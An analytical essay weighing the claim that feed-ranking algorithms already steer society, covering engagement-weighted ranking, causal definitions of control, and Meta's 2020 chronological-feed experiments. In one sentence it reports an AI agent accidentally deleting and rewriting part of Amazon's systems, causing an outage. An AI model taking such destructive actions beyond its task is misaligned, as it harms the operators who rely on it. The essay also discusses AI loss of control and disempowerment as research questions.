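# Do AI systems already direct human decisions? Testing the weak-control thesis against evidence on platform influence

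## The claim that algorithms already direct society, and the opposing view

A ranking algorithm is the software that selects and orders what a person sees on a service such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok or X. Billions of people use these services, and since the late 2010s a number of computer scientists, historians and lawyers have argued that ranking algorithms already steer what large numbers of people do and, through them, what governments respond to. "Weak-control thesis" is a label for this family of related claims, not an established term. "Weak" means that the software needs neither intentions nor general intelligence to have this effect, and does not refer to the effect's size. The thesis concerns the present, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI could erode human influence bit by bit as it replaces people in the economy, culture and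 the state.

The opposing view, the institutional account, holds that people, incentives and institutions still direct society and that algorithms carry out their choices. Managers decide what the software should maximize, advertisers pay for the result, users choose whom to follow and politicians choose whom to heed. Both sides accept that most feeds favour whatever holds attention, and that companies profit from this. Their disagreement is about causes, and it affects policy. A legislature that accepts the weak-control thesis will want to regulate ranking, while one that accepts the institutional account will look to ownership, business models and political parties, and may expect little from a change to the feed.

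### What the proponents claim

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known version of the claim in the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures. He said that the algorithms that select content on social media are not particularly intelligent, yet have "more power over people's cognitive intake than any dictator in human history" (quoted in New Statesman, 2021). A month earlier, in the interview *‘Yeah, we’re spooked’* (Davis, 2021), he had spoken explicitly of "control over our cognitive input".

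Read literally, both statements are about what people see. A dictator who owns every newspaper decides what people read, but not necessarily what they believe or do. Russell argues in the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022) that hundreds of small nudges a day, for days on end, can greatly change people's beliefs, preferences and opinions. Citing mathematical models, he adds that the software learns to change users so that they become more susceptible to whatever it will send them next. When the interviewer asked whether algorithms are destroying society, he replied that we do not know, because social media companies do not share their records of trillions of interactions a week.

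Russell's argument barely depends on the algorithms being intelligent. He counts anything that acts on what it perceives as an agent, including a thermostat. According to Computing's *Social media*, he told his Reith audience that the algorithms do not even know that human beings exist. He added that they cannot protect themselves, "but fortunately they have corporations for that". He also told the World Economic Forum that the clickbait and disinformation industries have hijacked the process for their own ends. These last two remarks show that Russell, the most prominent proponent of the weak-control thesis, does not think that the software acts alone.

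The historian Yuval Noah Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, went further in a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023). They wrote that social media was humanity's first contact with AI, and that humanity lost. This primitive AI created nothing and only chose which of other people's posts to show, according to what would spread furthest and draw the most reaction. They held that this was enough to increase polarization, damage mental health and unravel democracy. The essay offers thin support for these claims about whole societies. It links to two Wall Street Journal reports on what Facebook knew about its own products and to a poll in which most Republicans denied that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election fairly. None of this evidence compares a society that has ranked feeds with one that lacks them.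 According to the headline of one of the Journal reports, top executives rejected remedies, which fits the institutional account at least as well.

Harari's *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, bases the claim on a contrast with older media. Harari argues that a computer is a member of the network, rather than a channel like the printing press, because it can make decisions by itself. He applies this point to Myanmar in a passage reprinted in Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook’s Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, which faults Facebook for blaming its users and passing over acts "committed by Facebook's own algorithms". Two other remarks in the book support the opposing view. The prologue insists that power always comes from cooperation between large numbers of people. Harari also concedes, in a line quoted in Duncan's *Pulling Back the Silicon Curtain*, that the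 technology giants can usually design better algorithms when they are determined to. If so, a company that keeps a harmful algorithm has to some extent chosen it.

An earlier and more austere version appears in *Childhood's End*, an essay by the historian of technology George Dyson, excerpted in the blog post *There is no artificial intelligence* (2019). Dyson gives the example of a live traffic map. Once enough drivers follow it, the map controls the traffic, and no person is in control. Each driver is still free to ignore the map, but the pattern of traffic now depends on what the map displays, which in turn depends on the drivers. *Machine Manipulation*, an article in the University of Colorado Law Review, applies a similar idea to free speech law. It argues that a platform gives up some control over its editorial decisions when it delegates them to AI, and that the First Amendment should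 therefore protect those decisions less than it protects an editor's.

### What the opponents answer

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the opposing case in an essay against the physicist Max Tegmark, who had asked what will happen once machines outsmart people at all tasks. The essay argues that people decide which tasks machines perform and, because machines have no values, must tell them what to value and how much. An autonomous weapon selects and kills a target without an operator's approval, but the essay concludes that the people who built it and wrote its target profile still cause the killing and are responsible for it.

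The essay describes three orders of control. In the first, a single person or device adjusts its behaviour to its purpose, as a guided missile does when it homes in on a target its user chose. In the second, control is spread across the many actors in a social system. Their dealings with one another produce a language, a body of law or a system of prices, which coordinates all of them although none of them directs it. The third is public policy, a collective attempt to correct such systems when enough people dislike the results. The essay places AI in the second order, as a recent addition to social systems that are centuries old.

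This is a bigger concession than its tone suggests. Prices move millions of people in directions that no one intended, and Dyson's traffic is similar. The Internet Governance Project still denies that this puts the machine in charge, and its essay ends with "Always look for the human(s) behind the machine". That is sound advice about responsibility, but it oversimplifies the causes, because the people who choose a feed's objective do not choose everything that follows from it and may be as surprised by its effects as anyone else.

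Other critics say more about who controls the algorithms. Greg Linden (2023), in *The problem is not the algorithm*, argues that talk of an all-powerful algorithm attributes agency to something that has none and shifts responsibility away from the companies. The economist Maximilian Kasy, whose book is the subject of Jacobin's *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI* (2025), says that those who own the data, the computers and the expertise deliberately choose the objectives of AI systems for profit. *Digital Domination* (2025), a paper in political theory, argues that executives such as Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk direct how their companies' algorithms shape people, and answer to almost nobody for it. Expert comments in the Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* are divided in the same way. Avi Bar-Zeev, a developer who has worked for several large technology companies, wrote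 that the algorithm has control over us because we see only what it shows us. Ben Waber, who runs a behavioural analytics company, said in effect that people with power inside the organizations that deploy these systems control them and will continue to do so.

Other opponents doubt that feeds steer people much. In *Scapegoating the Algorithm*, Dan Williams starts from symptoms that nobody disputes, such as rampant political lies, conspiracy theories and a collapse of trust in science and journalism. According to the essay's subtitle, America's difficulties in agreeing on basic facts "run deeper than social media". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The New Control Society* (2025) also looks for larger forces. It observes that coffee shops from Sydney to Riyadh now have the same reclaimed wood and hanging bulbs. It also notes that professional basketball players took shots from all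 over the court twenty years ago but now shoot from the three-point line or close to the hoop, a change that is hard to attribute to feeds.

*In Defense of Algorithms*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, disputes what media scholars call the hypodermic needle theory, on which a message enters a passive audience like an injection and produces belief. The article cites research in which fake news made up less than 1% of regular news consumption. It also reports that the accounts involved in the Russian campaign around the 2016 American election spent about $100,000 on Facebook advertisements. Roughly a quarter of the advertisements reached nobody, according to a former Facebook vice-president, and more than half of the views came after election day. Ceren Budak and colleagues made the related argument in Nature in 2024 that most people see little false and inflammatory material,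 and that exposure is concentrated in a small fringe who look for it.

These findings weaken the more sensational versions of the weak-control thesis more than they weaken Russell's. His claim is about the ordering of everything a person sees, and a feed could in principle steer people with accurate posts from their own friends by showing some and burying others. A small fringe may also matter a good deal in politics. Proponents tend to cite how much people see through feeds, and opponents cite how little of it is fake or extreme, but neither quantity measures how differently people would behave if the feed worked another way.

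The institutional account therefore also contains two separate claims. Kasy and *Digital Domination* hold that owners use feeds to steer people, while Reason holds that feeds do not steer people much. A finding that ranking has little effect would support Reason and count against Russell, but it would count equally against Kasy, since owners can hardly control people through feeds that do not influence them. Part of the trouble is that even people who write at length about losing control seldom define the word, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI loss of control*.

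### How a ranking algorithm makes a feed

Facebook's first News Feed, in 2006, showed friends' posts in chronological order. Soon there were more posts than people were willing to read, and in 2013, according to Reason, the company largely replaced the chronological feed with a ranked one. Twitter made ranking its default in 2016. The order matters because people don't reach the end of their feeds. Instagram reported in 2016 that its users saw only 30% of the posts in theirs. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites this figure in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which is also the source for most of what follows.

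The software first gathers candidates, the posts it could show this user at this moment. On Facebook, these have come mainly from friends and pages the user follows. On TikTok's main feed, who the user follows hardly matters, and a stranger's post can compete with any other.

For each candidate post, the software then estimates the probability that the user would like it, comment on it, share it, or watch it to the end. It bases these estimates on how the user and people with similar habits reacted to earlier posts. These reactions are called engagement. Companies care about other things too, including revenue and whether users come back next month, but they have no good way to trace next month's visit to a single post. They can measure engagement within seconds for every post, so they use it as a proxy for their other goals.

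Next come the weights. A like and a comment are different events, and to compare posts the software has to combine them into one number:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + (weight of a reshare × chance of a reshare)

Real systems use more than three signals, but the form is the same. The invented example below ranks two posts in one person's feed under two sets of weights.

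| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a reshare | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 5, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Angry post about a local tax | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

The photograph ranks above the angry post when likes, comments and reshares have equal weight. If a comment or a reshare counts five times as much as a like, the angry post ranks higher, although neither the user nor the posts have changed.

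The software then sorts the candidates by score, usually after adjustments such as demotion, in which the platform ranks a post it considers harmful lower without removing it. Small adjustments can have large effects where posts spread from person to person. In a simulation by Narayanan, a 10% cut in the chance that a user sees a post hardly changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. He warns against taking the particular numbers seriously and uses them to show that reach need not fall in proportion to the cut.

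Finally, the user responds, and the response becomes data for the next round of predictions. If she scrolls past a recommended video on YouTube, the system records a watch time of zero. People who make content learn as well. Narayanan notes that American politicians became less civil online because uncivil posts drew more attention. Their posts then join the pool from which the software chooses. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) treats this loop as the central fact about recommender systems: users' choices train the software, and the software's suggestions shape their next choices. This loop, more than any single ranking decision, is the mechanism behind the weak-control thesis, because it can change behaviour greatly without anyone having planned the result.

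The software estimates how likely a user is to comment on a post, but people at the company choose the weights, such as counting a comment as worth five likes. Facebook's managers settled on a weighted mixture of likes, reactions, comments and reshares and named it "Meaningful Social Interactions". Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Uploaders responded with misleading and sexualized thumbnails, which soon became ubiquitous, and YouTube switched to expected watch time. Adherents of the institutional account will point out that people chose the original target and people replaced it. Proponents of the weak-control thesis can reply, also accurately, that nobody planned the flood of clickbait and that it arrived before the correction. Narayanan refuses to blame only the algorithm or only the users because, he argues, many of these effects arise from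 the interaction of the two. He thinks researchers are not close to being able to observe the whole loop.

A chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London, told Computing that ordering by time is an algorithm too. It is biased towards whoever posts most often. "The effect of the algorithm" therefore always means the effect of one ordering rule compared with another, and a study's result depends on which other rule the researchers picked.

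### How an experiment measures the effect of a feed

If people with ranked feeds were angrier about politics than people with chronological ones, that would tell us little about the effect of ranking, because calmer people may simply choose chronological feeds. A randomized experiment assigns the feeds by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by chance, even in traits nobody measured. Any later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the feed.

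In a hypothetical experiment, a platform recruits 2,000 users and randomly assigns 1,000 of them to a chronological feed for three months, while the other 1,000 keep the ranked feed. At the end, everyone rates how warmly they feel towards their own party and the other party on scales from 0 to 100. The gap between the two ratings, a common measure of affective polarization, averages 50 points in the ranked group and 49 in the chronological group.

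Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people given the chronological feed dislike it and switch back on the first day. Excluding them because they barely used the feed could bias the comparison. They may be the strongest partisans, in which case the chronological group would look calmer without them even if the feed had no effect. Researchers therefore usually compare the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not people complied. The result is called the intention-to-treat effect, and here it is a reduction of one point. A regulator can use it to estimate what would happen if people were given this feed but remained free to leave it. The effect on those who keep the feed may be larger. If the 200 who left were unaffected, the other 800 must have moved by 1.25 points on average to produce the overall difference.

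Whether one point is a lot depends on how much people differ to begin with, which the standard deviation (s.d.) measures. If the gap has an s.d. of 20 points and follows a typical bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people fall within 20 points of the average. One point is a twentieth of that, or 0.05 s.d., which would move someone from the exact middle of the group to roughly the 48th percentile. Researchers who study feeds use this unit throughout their work because it lets them compare studies that ask different questions on different scales.

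The estimate also depends on chance, since another random division of the same 2,000 people would have given a somewhat different answer. A confidence interval shows the size of this uncertainty. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true effect. For two groups of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 20, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(20²/1,000 + 20²/1,000), or about 0.9 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from a reduction of 2.75 points to an increase of 0.75, or from −0.14 to +0.04 standard deviations.

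The experiment has not shown whether the chronological feed reduces polarization, because this interval includes both zero and a reduction almost three times as large as the estimate. Only a bigger experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. With 20,000 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would shrink to between −1.4 and −0.6 points. The experimenters could then rule out chance with some confidence, but the effect would still be a twentieth of a standard deviation.

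## What would count as control, and what would refute the claim

Even a very large experiment on a feed could not show whether the feed controls people, because the two sides have not agreed on what control is. If it means any effect on what people do, the weak-control thesis is true whatever an experiment finds, but uninteresting, since a motorway also changes where people live and a newspaper changes what they talk about. If it means giving commands and intending people to obey them, the thesis is false before anyone collects data, because no feed gives orders and Russell himself says that the software does not know that human beings exist.

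Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but never control it, because the system responds according to its own logic. By that standard, Facebook's managers and elected governments have no more control than the feed does. Chin and colleagues reply that the proposed alternative, watching how a system behaves and then shaping the conditions around it, closely resembles control. Their reply is persuasive, because a government that taxes cigarettes to reduce smoking and then sees smoking fall has achieved its aim without ordering anyone to stop.

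### Influence

Influence means making a difference to what someone believes or does. The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation makes this definition precise. As *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) summarizes it, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes causes, on such theories, as "handles or devices for manipulating effects".

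An intervention has to change X without changing Y by some other route. Randomly assigning feeds meets this condition, unlike letting users choose their own, so the randomized experiment applies the definition directly.

The account also removes one apparent conflict between the two sides, since a person and a machine can both be causes of the same outcome. Suppose a manager raises the weight on comments, the software moves angry posts up, and a user who reads them quarrels with her neighbour. If changing any one of these steps would have prevented the quarrel, then the manager's decision, the weight and the order of the posts are all causes of it. A later section takes up the separate question of how to divide responsibility among owners, users and software.

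Woodward separately defines X as a direct cause of Y if changing X would change Y while interventions hold all the other variables under study fixed. A researcher who changes one person's feed but leaves her friends' feeds alone has held her friends roughly fixed, and so will miss any effect that would have reached her through them.

Passing the interventionist test proves little by itself. The philosopher of biology Marcel Weber, in *Coherent Causal Control*, observes that causation in this sense can be rather weak, and so he reserves his own notion of control for causes with large effects, such as one that can move an outcome from below 10% to above 90%. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) offers a continuous measure instead. Entropy is uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Causal entropy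 is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after someone sets X:

causal entropy = sum over all settings x of (chance of choosing x) × (entropy of Y after setting X to x)

If X has no effect on Y, the causal entropy equals Y's initial entropy. The further it falls below that, the more the setting of X determines Y.

An invented referendum shows how much depends on the choice of Y. Opinion is evenly split. One setting of a feed makes each voter 51% likely to vote yes, and another makes each voter 49% likely to. Before anyone chooses a setting, a single vote has an entropy of 1 bit. Afterwards it has

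−0.51 × log₂ 0.51 − 0.49 × log₂ 0.49 ≈ 0.9997 bits

Knowing the setting removes only 0.03% of the uncertainty about what one person will do. Now let Y be the result of the referendum. If a million people vote independently, chance typically moves the yes share by about 0.05 percentage points. The feed moves it by a full point in one direction or the other, twenty times as much, so the setting practically decides the result. Knowing the setting therefore reduces the uncertainty about which side wins from 1 bit to almost nothing.

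The same feed thus has a negligible influence on each voter but an overwhelming influence on the outcome. The example assumes a tied race, independent votes and no rival pushing the other way, conditions that real elections seldom meet. But it shows that a feed can decide an election even when people barely respond to it, so a claim about control is incomplete unless it specifies the outcome being controlled.

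Perfect control is the far end of the scale, and the weak-control thesis does not require it. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) gives two requirements for perfect control. Y must vary only as a result of what someone does to X, and manipulating X must be able to produce every possible value of Y. In the referendum, the feed comes close to meeting both requirements for the result, but it falls far short of the first for a single vote.

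### Steering

Steering is influence that pushes many people in a consistent direction. A feed could influence millions of people without steering them, and a difference between two groups in one experiment is not enough to show steering. *Causation in Biology* (Woodward, 2009) describes three ways in which causes differ, and all three apply to feeds.

Stability is whether the relationship between cause and effect holds when background conditions change. If a ranked feed raised turnout at one election and lowered it at the next, it would have influenced both electorates without steering them. Proportionality means describing the cause at the right level of detail. "The algorithm" is often too coarse. If the weight on comments produces the whole effect, that weight is the cause to name, and a regulator who banned all ranking would also ban much that did no harm.

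Specificity, the third, distinguishes fine-grained control over what happens from merely switching it on or off. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) explains that biologists draw a similar line between instructive and permissive causes. A single protein can trigger the growth of an entire body part, but in such cases biologists say that the protein merely permits the growth. A feed might similarly release political hostility that parties and broadcasters had built up over decades. It would then have a large effect on politics without determining whom people were hostile to.

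Experiments that switch ranking on or off, which the next section covers, test for a gate. To test for a rudder, researchers need to try several settings and check whether the outcome follows each one. Experiments that change the kind of post a feed promotes come closer to this.

"Consistent direction" is also harder to define because feeds are personal, and a feed can push users in opposite directions while having one consistent overall effect. Weber's main example, the hormone insulin, works in a similar way. It makes organs take up glucose, makes the liver and muscles store it, stimulates the production of fatty acids and inhibits their breakdown. Some processes speed up and others slow down, but together they put the body into storage mode. Now suppose a feed moved left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right. Its average effect on left–right opinion could be zero,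 even though it greatly and consistently widened the distance between the two camps. A researcher who measured only the average would report no steering. Researchers therefore need to name the outcome before they see the data. Otherwise a proponent can search through dozens of outcomes until one shows a pattern, and an opponent can pick an average in which opposite movements cancel.

### Control, and the feed's target

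Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, a lottery winner did not control the win, because nobody can win reliably without cheating, and humanity does not control the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. Likewise, if Americans would have grown more polarized without ranked feeds, then growing polarization is not evidence that anything controlled it.

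The definition separates the entity, which sets goals, from the system it uses to achieve them. An entity can be a person, a company or a research community. Chin and colleagues also allow for an AI, conscious or not, that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way. They list four conditions for being in control. The entity must be able to set goals and reset them when they fail. Its system must have a working control loop that repeatedly senses the surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes. The system must also have enough capacity to counteract whatever disturbs it, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. If parts of the system have their own goals, those goals must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole.

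Their running example is a thermostat in an office that someone wants to keep within two degrees of 20°C. On a cold morning the sensor reads 17°C. The thermostat compares this with its target and turns on the heating, which is its actuator (the part that acts on the world). When the sensor registers that the room has warmed up, the thermostat turns the heating off. Variety requires both enough power and frequent enough readings. A heater too weak for a blizzard will fail, and so will a strong one whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year. Alignment fails if a colleague sets the air conditioning in the same room to 16°C.

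If someone opens a window in a room with a thermostat, the temperature drops, the heating comes on and the temperature recovers. A heater with a jammed switch also warms the room, but it runs at the same rate whether the window is open or shut. An observer can therefore tell control from steady pressure, without knowing anything about intentions, by disturbing an outcome and watching whether the system restores it.

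In Chin and colleagues' terms, the office manager is in control and the thermostat is her system, because the thermostat does not set its own target. An ordinary recommender seems to be a system too. The weak-control thesis explicitly does not require machine intentions, so it needs a less demanding concept of control. From here on, control means steering towards a target and using feedback to correct misses, whoever chose the target, so a thermostat has control.

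A feed has the same parts. Its sensors are the records of clicks, comments and viewing time, and its actuator is the order of the posts. Its target is the highest engagement it can get, which differs slightly from a thermostat's target of 20°C because there is no level at which the ranking algorithm stops. But it responds to a disturbance in a similar way. Suppose a user loses interest in cooking videos when the football season starts. Her viewing time drops, the algorithm updates its predictions and ranks football higher, and her viewing time recovers. The feed's variety consists of the posts it can choose from, none of which can counteract her putting the phone away.

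A feed's software does not measure or correct users' political opinions. If a user drifts from the left to the right over a year and watches just as much throughout, the software registers that she clicks on different things and serves those. It does not correct her politics in either direction. Similarly, heating an office dries the air, sometimes enough to bother everyone in it, but the thermostat neither measures humidity nor corrects it. A feed may also affect political opinion strongly and in a consistent direction, which would be steering but not control.

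This doesn't settle the matter, because if Russell is right that the software learns to make users more susceptible, the loop does act on preferences, changing them as a means of raising engagement. The target would still be engagement, and the software would stop promoting any opinion that no longer raised it. Whether recommenders do this is an empirical question, covered in a later section.

The other complication is that a feed operates inside larger loops. A political campaign posts ten messages, sees which two spread and writes more like them. The campaign does have a target for opinions, or at least for votes, and it uses the feed as part of its actuator. Managers run a slower loop when they read user surveys and adjust the weights. Before 2012, YouTube's software was good at getting clicks, but clicks had stopped being a sign of what the company wanted. The inner loop worked while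 the company's control over its own product weakened. In Chin and colleagues' terms, this was a failure of alignment.

This criterion creates a problem for proponents because it also covers a newspaper editor who changes the front page in response to sales. The editor is running a control loop with readers' attention as the target. Feeds do this within seconds and for each person separately, which may matter enormously, but control over engagement is not in itself new or peculiar to AI.

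### Whether control needs intent

Feeds do involve intent. Companies collect data about people and choose what to show them in order to change what they do, if only to make them stay longer or buy something. But the companies may well not intend the combined effect of billions of such choices. Similarly, shareholders who sell in a falling market intend to limit their own losses, but together they deepen the crash.

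The tests below leave out intent because it is poor evidence of effect. A campaign can spend a fortune trying to swing an election and fail, and a memo in which executives hoped to change voters' minds would not show whether any minds changed. The disturbance test works equally well whether or not anyone planned the result. Intent does matter for blame, since deliberately exploiting someone's weakness wrongs them in a way that an accident does not.

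Most of these tests would miss one effect. Citizens who believe that a feed has brainwashed their opponents may stop arguing with them in good faith, even if the feed never changed a vote. That belief would then damage politics by itself. Switching the ranking off for some users would not reveal the damage, because those users would still believe that feeds control everyone else.

### Losing control when nothing gains it

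Chin and colleagues point out that several parties can lose control at once. They reject the assumption, common in debates about AI, that control is a fixed quantity and machines must gain whatever people lose. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, in which ordinary trading algorithms reacted to one another in a rapid loop. The stock market briefly collapsed, but no algorithm gained control of it. They also describe an outage of more than 13 hours at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, after an AI agent accidentally deleted and rewrote part of the company's own systems.

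Their most useful example for feeds is a voter who wants to choose the candidate who best serves her interests. To do that, she needs a representative picture of the world. If a recommender filters what reaches her, her own control loop can fail at the sensing stage. She then has less control over her vote, but nothing else necessarily has more. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) similarly argue that future superhuman AI systems could deplete people's capacity to direct their own lives, even if the systems do what people ask and do not seek power. In their simulations, an AI could drastically change people's values even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulated environments were simple, and the results do not measure the influence of any existing feed.

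Chin and colleagues extend the point to radicalization. They count it as a loss of control when someone who wants a fair and peaceful society adopts, after months of watching extreme videos, aims that work against it, even if she achieves her new aims. This is harder to accept as a test, because she may reply that she has changed her mind about what fairness requires, and no experiment can determine whether she is mistaken about her own deeper goals.

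The idea of loss without gain, in which people lose control over their decisions but no system gains it, is a real contribution because it shows that feeds could do serious harm even if the weak-control thesis is false. It cannot support the thesis, though, because people can lose control without being steered. A power cut, for example, takes away a whole city's control over its evening without steering anyone towards anything. Evidence that feeds leave people less informed or more distracted therefore shows only loss. To establish steering, a proponent must also show that feeds move people's decisions in a particular direction.

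### Five claims and their tests

People on both sides move between claims of very different strength, often within a paragraph. Russell's statements range from claims about what people see to claims about a feedback loop that changes people. Harari, Harris and Raskin assert that social media steers people when they write that it increased polarization. The table ranks these claims by strength.

| Claim | What it means for a feed | Evidence needed | Result that would refute it |
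|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The ranking determines which posts people see | Records of what comparable users see under two ordering rules | Users see nearly the same posts under both rules |
| Influence | People would believe or do something different under another ordering rule | A randomized change of feed, followed by a difference in a belief or action that researchers chose in advance | A confidence interval that contains only effects too small to matter |
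| Steering | The feed pushes many people in a consistent direction on a named outcome | Influence in the same direction across groups, places and years, and at a scale that affects the whole population | Effects that cancel out, or that change direction from one setting to the next |
| Control towards a target | The system senses a named outcome and corrects it when it misses the target | After a disturbance, the system changes what it shows and the outcome recovers | The outcome shifts and the system does not respond, or responds without bringing it back |
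| Resistance to correction | The outcome persists when people with the power to change the system try to change it | A serious attempt at correction, after which the system or those who depend on it restore the old outcome | People change the target or the weights, and the outcome changes and stays changed |

The weak-control thesis is a claim about steering, so it requires the third claim, although the word "control" in its name suggests the fourth. There is plenty of evidence for exposure, but exposure alone supports neither claim. A road network satisfies the first three claims even though it senses nothing. The institutional account, which holds the owners responsible, is consistent with every claim in the table, so these tests measure what feeds do without settling who is acting through them.

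Each test applies to one outcome at a time, since a feed can control viewing time without controlling opinions. Failing a test lower in the table also does not always mean failing the tests above it. An experiment that changes individual people's feeds may find no influence on those people, but the feed could still steer a society through politicians and journalists who adapt to it. Researchers would have to compare whole communities to refute that kind of steering.

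How much a system resists correction also depends on who is trying to correct it. Chin and colleagues note that an organization that has paid heavily for an AI system may be reluctant to replace it when its goals change, and that some fully automated systems may be practically impossible to turn off. YouTube replaced clicks with expected watch time, which is evidence against resistance to correction by the company itself. A user or a small country that wanted the same change might have had no way to get it. The old outcome can also return even if the software doesn't resist correction, if uploaders who can no longer profit from misleading thumbnails find another form of bait.

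To test a claim of influence, the two sides would have to agree beforehand on what size of effect is too small to matter, and they rarely do. Suppose they settle on 0.1 standard deviations. The smaller of the two invented experiments in the previous section would not refute the claim, because its interval, −0.14 to +0.04, includes effects larger than 0.1. The larger experiment, with an interval from −0.07 to −0.03, would show that the feed influences people, but not enough to matter. A proponent could still object that 0.1 is the wrong threshold for a close election, as the referendum example suggests, but would have to do so before seeing the result.

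## Experiments that switch a feed algorithm off or on

### Switching ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

In the autumn of 2020, during the American presidential election, academics working with Meta gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. Andrew Guess and colleagues published the results in Science in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarization, but found no sign that it did.

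The researchers recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group had the chronological feed and the rest kept the ranked one. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), the team invited participants to complete five surveys and weighted the results by traits such as predicted ideology, number of friends and days active. Weighting helps the results represent the platforms' users in general, not only those who volunteer for research.

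Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they wrote. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who observed the project as its rapporteur, called the studies rigorous and transparent. According to Iyer, he also concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

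People who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the ranked group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Some of them spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

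What people saw on Facebook also changed. Political posts, which made up 13.5% of feeds on average, rose by 15.2%. Posts from untrustworthy sources, 2.6% of feeds, rose by 68.8%, while posts with uncivil content, 3.2% of feeds, fell by 43%. People also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. On Instagram, political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources rose by less, and uncivil posts did not fall.

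After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or reported turnout. The study was probably large enough to detect a modest effect. If the 23,000 Facebook users had been split equally and weighted equally, the 95% confidence interval would have extended about 0.026 s.d. either side of the estimate. Unequal groups and weighting widen that interval, but they would have to widen it more than fourfold to hide an effect of 0.12 s.d., the size that a later experiment found on X.

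A null result can also occur when effects cancel out. People with the chronological feed saw more untrustworthy posts but fewer uncivil ones, and spent less time on the feed overall. If these changes push attitudes in different directions, the net effect could be close to zero. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, suggested other possible explanations: three months may be too short, the platforms had already existed for well over a decade, and people have other sources of information. The participants' friends also mostly kept their ranked feeds, so ranking still affected what those friends saw and passed on.

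### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Meta and some headline writers presented the findings as evidence that algorithms do not harm democracy by polarizing people, as AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study* complained. A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking around the election. These "break-glass" measures were meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible while claims of voter fraud were spreading. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the experiment's control condition, the ranked feed, while the experiment was running.

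Using a separate set of data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues counted how often Facebook users viewed news from more than a thousand outlets. The share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during the period from election day, 3 November, until the following March. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. (This is the 68.8% increase above, restated with the chronological feed as the baseline.) Bagchi and colleagues argued that the emergency measures could account for a considerable part of that gap.

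By a rough calculation, the emergency measures may account for nearly half of the gap between the two feeds. The ranked feed had 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed, a gap of 41%. If the measures had reduced the ranked feed's number by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76), and the gap would have been 22%. The true correction could be smaller, since election day came almost six weeks into a thirteen-week experiment. It could also be larger, because a surge in election misinformation may have masked some of the drop. The comparison is also inexact because Bagchi and colleagues relied on ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted every post from accounts with two or more reports against them.

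Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues replied that this caveat did not cover a ranking system that changed partway through the study. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions, and both Meta and its academic partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of Science, said no correction was warranted, but the journal published an editorial to alert readers, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

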